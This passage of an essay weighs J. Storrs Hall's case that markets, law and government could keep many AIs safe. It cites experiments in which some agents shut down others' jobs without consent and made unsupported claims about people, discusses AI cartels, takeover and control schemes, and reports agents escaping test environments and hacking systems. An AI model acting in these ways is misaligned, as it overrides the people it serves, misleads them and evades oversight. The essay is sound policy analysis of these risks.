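AIs working for rival owners could collude in a similar way, and Hall's mechanisms would help them. A cartel is more stable when its members plan far ahead and can watch each other closely, and readable code would let them prove that they were keeping to the agreement. Hall himself wrote that AIs might shut humans out of their societies and refuse to deal with them, "and we would deserve it," if humans turned out to be the least honest of all thinking creatures.

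### Experiments with AI agents

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament with Axelrod's payoffs in which language models played against classic strategies, with each pairing repeated 20 times. The models won more games, and by larger margins, as the number of rounds increased, which suggests that they can use a partner's past moves. Winning more games does not show that the models are cooperative, because tit for tat, a cooperative strategy, wins tournaments without ever outscoring its opponent in a single game. The wording of the instructions also strongly affected how the models played.

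In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a setting closer to Hall's world of machines with different goals. They built 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource, and compared a single AI agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams achieved 30% when their agents could communicate and 7% when they could not.

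GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. In separate scenarios where agents arranged group meals and trips, Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs.

Much of the failure had little to do with selfishness. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, agents often committed to an order before reading a message another agent had already sent. The runs were also separate, so no agent could carry a reputation from one to the next. The experiment therefore does not test whether the repeated dealings Hall relied on would work.

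One result favors Hall's plan to build good conduct into AIs. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the same rules about booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams, in which no agent was in charge, rose from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

Agents can also get in one another's way because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents shared eight jobs. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed 6 jobs on average. When each agent received a different number in its instructions, the average rose to 7.25, apparently because the agents stopped making the same choice. Giving all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.12. Hall's AIs, which come from many makers, might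 have less of this problem than copies of one model would.

AIs that mean well toward one another can still produce bad results for outsiders. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases, but it also had to keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. In some runs a single agent built the program, and in others a team did, with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's safety score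 was only 3 points lower with a team.

Each team member concentrated on its own part of the program rather than cheating the others, and the members were less likely than a single agent to test the whole system, notice the danger and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, which suggests that mutual observation may not be enough. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorized to change any part of it.

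## Whether markets and law would protect people

AIs that keep their promises to one another could still neglect or exploit people. Hall relied on government and markets to prevent this, and he set out the political part of his argument in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*.

### Government as a machine

Hall was answering Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski had written that once machines do everything better than people, either the machines will make all their own decisions or humans will keep control of them. Hall thought this left out a third possibility, and gave the US government as an example.

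Hall reasoned that a government, like a complex computer program, is a set of rules. In the 2000 version of the argument, Hall compared many officials to a machine's sensors because they recognize when a situation fits the "if" part of a rule, and the law then determines what happens. The rules exist to make people act differently than they otherwise would, and bureaucracies are as notorious as computers for lacking common sense.

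No single voter has significant power over the government, yet politicians have to pay close attention to what voters want. Hall compared voters to millions of nerves of pain and pleasure that feed into the government. In his view, people control the government collectively but not individually, and such a system can behave better than its members.

Hall's evidence was the record of government killings in the twentieth century, which he put at more than 200 million deaths, mostly under one ruler or a small group. He argued that Americans are no more moral than Germans or Russians, so the difference must come from the system. He concluded that builders need not tie each superintelligent AI to the will of the people, as long as the AIs are supervised by systems that are tied to it. He added that government would have to become more intelligent.

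The history supports spreading power among people, but a system that responds to signals mainly protects those who can send them. The United States had elections and a separation of powers for more than 70 years before it abolished slavery, and enslaved people could not vote. Hall's argument therefore depends on people keeping their influence after machines become more capable than they are.

Supervisors also have to keep up with the AIs. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to oversee them in real time and need to set up safeguards beforehand. Hall's more intelligent government would presumably use AIs to monitor other AIs, and voters would then have to trust the AIs doing the monitoring.

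### Police, punishment and corporate AIs

In *Beyond AI*, Hall argued that police deter wrongdoers better than the desire for revenge does, and that this desire can do more harm than good where there are police. AIs without strong emotions could leave enforcement to a shared institution.

Markets and law can reward or punish an AI only if it has some self-interest. Hall therefore counted self-interest as a help in governing AIs, though he also listed it among the dangers. Copying makes punishment harder, because an AI with thousands of copies may lose little when one is shut down.

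Hall also thought AIs would have reason to value the rule of law. He cited a 2006 World Bank survey that put wealth in high-income countries at $439,063 per person. About 80% of it was intangible, and roughly half of that was the value of institutions. An AI that destroyed those institutions would destroy much of the wealth it might want. But the other half was people's education and skills, which would lose value if machines could do the same work. AIs might also keep the courts that enforce their contracts while dropping the laws that protect people.

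Hall expected advanced AI to appear first in corporate management, where a good decision-maker would be worth at least a million dollars, and next in the military. He warned that companies would very likely program their AIs to compete first and consider ethics or the environment later, if at all. Managers' legal duties to shareholders might even require this. In 2000 he had also observed that corporations are notorious for influencing lawmaking, so the AIs' owners would help write the rules for supervising them. He argued then that corporations and machines need consciences too, because we would harshly judge a person whose only moral rule was to obey the law.

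### What comparative advantage guarantees

Hall argues that AIs would gain from trading with people even if the AIs were better at everything. In his example, you can make 8 widgets or 4 of the more complicated doohickeys in an hour, and your neighbor Joe can make 1 of either in the same time. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys. You then trade 12 of your widgets for Joe's 8 doohickeys.

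You end up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. You both gain through what economists call comparative advantage, because a doohickey takes you as long to make as 2 widgets but takes Joe only as long as 1. Any trade at between 1 and 2 widgets per doohickey benefits you both, and Hall uses 1.5.

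In the same example, trade does not guarantee Joe a living. He makes one doohickey an hour, and you will never pay him more than 2 widgets for it, because you could make it yourself in the time it takes you to make 2 widgets. If you become 1,000 times as productive at both goods, that ratio stays the same, so Joe still cannot earn more than 2 widgets an hour. If food and rent cost 20 widgets a day, he cannot cover them with eight hours of work, which earns him at most 16 widgets.

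Meanwhile, you have less and less reason to trade with Joe. At Hall's price, the trade saves you the time it takes to make 4 widgets, which is half an hour a day at first but only 1.8 seconds once you make 8,000 widgets an hour. If dealing with Joe takes longer than that, you are better off not trading.

Joe does better if you improve unevenly. If you learn to make 80 widgets an hour but still only 4 doohickeys, you give up 20 widgets for each doohickey you make, and Joe could earn up to 20 widgets an hour. People could prosper the same way if AIs became much better at some kinds of work and hardly better at others.

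But AIs can also copy themselves. Suppose an extra copy of you costs 2 widgets an hour to run and makes 4 doohickeys an hour, so each doohickey costs you half a widget. As long as you can keep adding copies at that price, you will never pay Joe more than half a widget for a doohickey. He would do better to spend the hour making a widget for himself, so he no longer gains anything by trading with you.

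Comparative advantage also assumes that you respect Joe's property. It shows that trading with him is better than ignoring him, but not that trading is better than taking his workshop. Hall needed police and courts to prevent that, so his economic argument depends on his political one.

Later writers who share Hall's general approach have conceded that wages may not be enough. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expected human skills to have little or no economic value once AI fully surpasses people. They wanted people to own capital instead, because a fast-growing economy would pay very high returns on it. They proposed Drexler's "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of each share at first, to protect inexperienced owners from early mistakes.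 People could then live without wages, but only if someone enforced their property rights against much more capable AIs.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The main objection to Hall's political argument applies even if no AI rebels. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people largely because they needed them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and companies need employees and customers. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labor. If AIs did most of the work, governments and companies could prosper without most people.

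Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil revenue. An oil-funded government depends less on taxpayers and can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Their argument also applies to Hall's police. Human police and soldiers come from the population they control and can refuse to fire on it. Automated forces would remove that check, and might be able to predict and stop protests before they began. Police can replace private revenge, but people then need some way to restrain the police.

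People might keep the vote and still lose influence. Politicians could come to rely on AIs to advise them on which laws to pass, and to draft and interpret those laws. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying. In Hall's terms, the nerves would still carry signals, but ignoring them would hurt the government less.

Welfare payments could replace lost wages, but a government that handed out the wealth produced by AIs would have great power over the people who lived on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

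History only partly supports this argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while they have power can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Democracies also support many people who are too old or too ill to work, although those people can usually vote or have relatives who can. No country has run without human labor, so neither Hall nor his critics can cite a direct test.

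*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If accidents or shortages slowed AI progress, governments would have more time to protect people's influence while they still depended on human work.

### Legal rights for AIs

To keep humans safe, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They describe people and AIs with conflicting goals as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disable or destroy the other, though both would lose heavily in the conflict. If courts enforced contracts between them, both sides could gain far more from a long series of small trades than from a war. Merely protecting AIs from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would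 have little effect.

Hall expected robots to start with responsibilities but no rights, the reverse of babies, and eventually to seek both. He thought people would come to see owning a responsible AI as a kind of slavery, and that free AIs could do more for society. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also fits his ideas about punishment, because a court could punish an AI that owns property by taking some of it away.

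Salib and Goldstein think trade could remain worthwhile longer than many people expect. They imagine an AI that values only prime numbers and never has enough computer chips to look for them. It might offer people something it could easily produce, such as a vaccine, in exchange for maintaining its servers, so that it could use every chip for its search.

Trade protects people only while chips are scarce and the AI can't get more of them by taking what people need. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade might not save people if covering the Earth with solar panels were by far the cheapest way for the AI to expand.

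Critics add that AIs with property rights could eventually own nearly everything and would then respect human property only if they chose to. A limit on how much each AI may own would help only if it also covered the AI's copies and subsidiaries. Legal rights might therefore give AIs a reason to cooperate at first without protecting people later.

### Civilization with AIs in it

Peterson and colleagues regard civilization as an existing superintelligence because it solves problems that no individual could. They think it mostly serves people, since people make voluntary deals only when they expect to benefit. They would add many AIs that serve different owners and check one another, rather than replace civilization with one well-designed AI. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design a perfect government.

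In their view, civilization has already passed a test of this kind by living with corporations and states, which are also superintelligences. But those organizations have always consisted of people and needed their cooperation, so that experience does not test what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a later book, develops the same idea. It acknowledges that AIs may outcompete people at everything, but expresses hope that they will still find human differences useful. It also attributes humanity's atrocities against animals to the lack of any system for voluntary dealings between species. This precedent is discouraging because humans were the stronger party and seldom saw a reason to create such a system.

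Neither work cites Hall, although he had been the institute's president. The resemblance may come from Drexler, who commented on a draft of Hall's 2000 paper. Both works quote Drexler's suggestion that AI systems can control AI systems.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give a much more detailed plan for the supervision Hall wanted, though they do not cite him either. The Google DeepMind researchers think human-level general intelligence may first emerge from a network of specialized AI agents that buy and sell services. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner and would deposit a bond before doing risky work. It would lose the bond if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when risks rose too high, and regulators would stop any agent or group from gathering too much computing power.

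If several agents caused harm together, courts could treat them like a company, which is liable as a whole for what its employees do. Tomašev and colleagues would also require human approval before agents' actions affected the outside world, but they admit that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people giving approval.

Competition could also undermine these safeguards. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers among AI agents, also treats this as unfinished work and warns against certification rules that penalize the agents that comply. Even if the safeguards worked, they would mainly prevent harmful behavior. They would not give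 people an income or make governments depend on the people they govern.

### Regulators and courts in 2026

Governments have begun to use some of the powers that Hall's argument requires. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

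Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This resembles Hall's scheme, since a body that answers to elected governments would supervise the AIs through their owners. But the Commission would be acting after the break-ins. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) also says some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

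Competition law helps keep power dispersed, as Hall wanted, but people can also use it against companies that try to be cautious together. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or clear guidance, companies may hesitate to agree on limits that none of them would adopt alone.

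### Would binding law be a singleton?

The law cannot protect people from AIs beyond its reach. To protect them from every AI, it would have to bind all AIs and be strong enough that no coalition could defy it, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Hall's preference for many powers may therefore lead to the kind of order he seemed to be arguing against.

Peterson and colleagues describe a defense network whose parts would watch one another and take immediate physical action against any part that broke the rules. The network would have "an effective monopoly of force", although no single person or AI would command it. This is close to Yudkowsky's "galactic operating system" under majority control. Peterson and colleagues want every country to switch the network on at the same moment, because the first country able to build it might attack the others instead, a danger for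 which they have no simple answer.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that their markets would also need some central enforcement. If powerful people or the AIs took control of it, they could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Spreading enforcement among several independent bodies would make it harder to take over, but those bodies would still have to act together against a dangerous AI.

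A treaty among roughly equal powers would not create a singleton, because its members could break it. There would be no single ruler whose mistakes nobody else could correct, but people would be safe only as long as the balance of power lasted.

Even if both sides accept some binding order, they disagree about who should control it and how. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, and act on it. Hall wanted people to keep sending signals so they could change course after seeing the results. His approach requires less foresight from the designers, but it works only while people can still punish a government for ignoring them.
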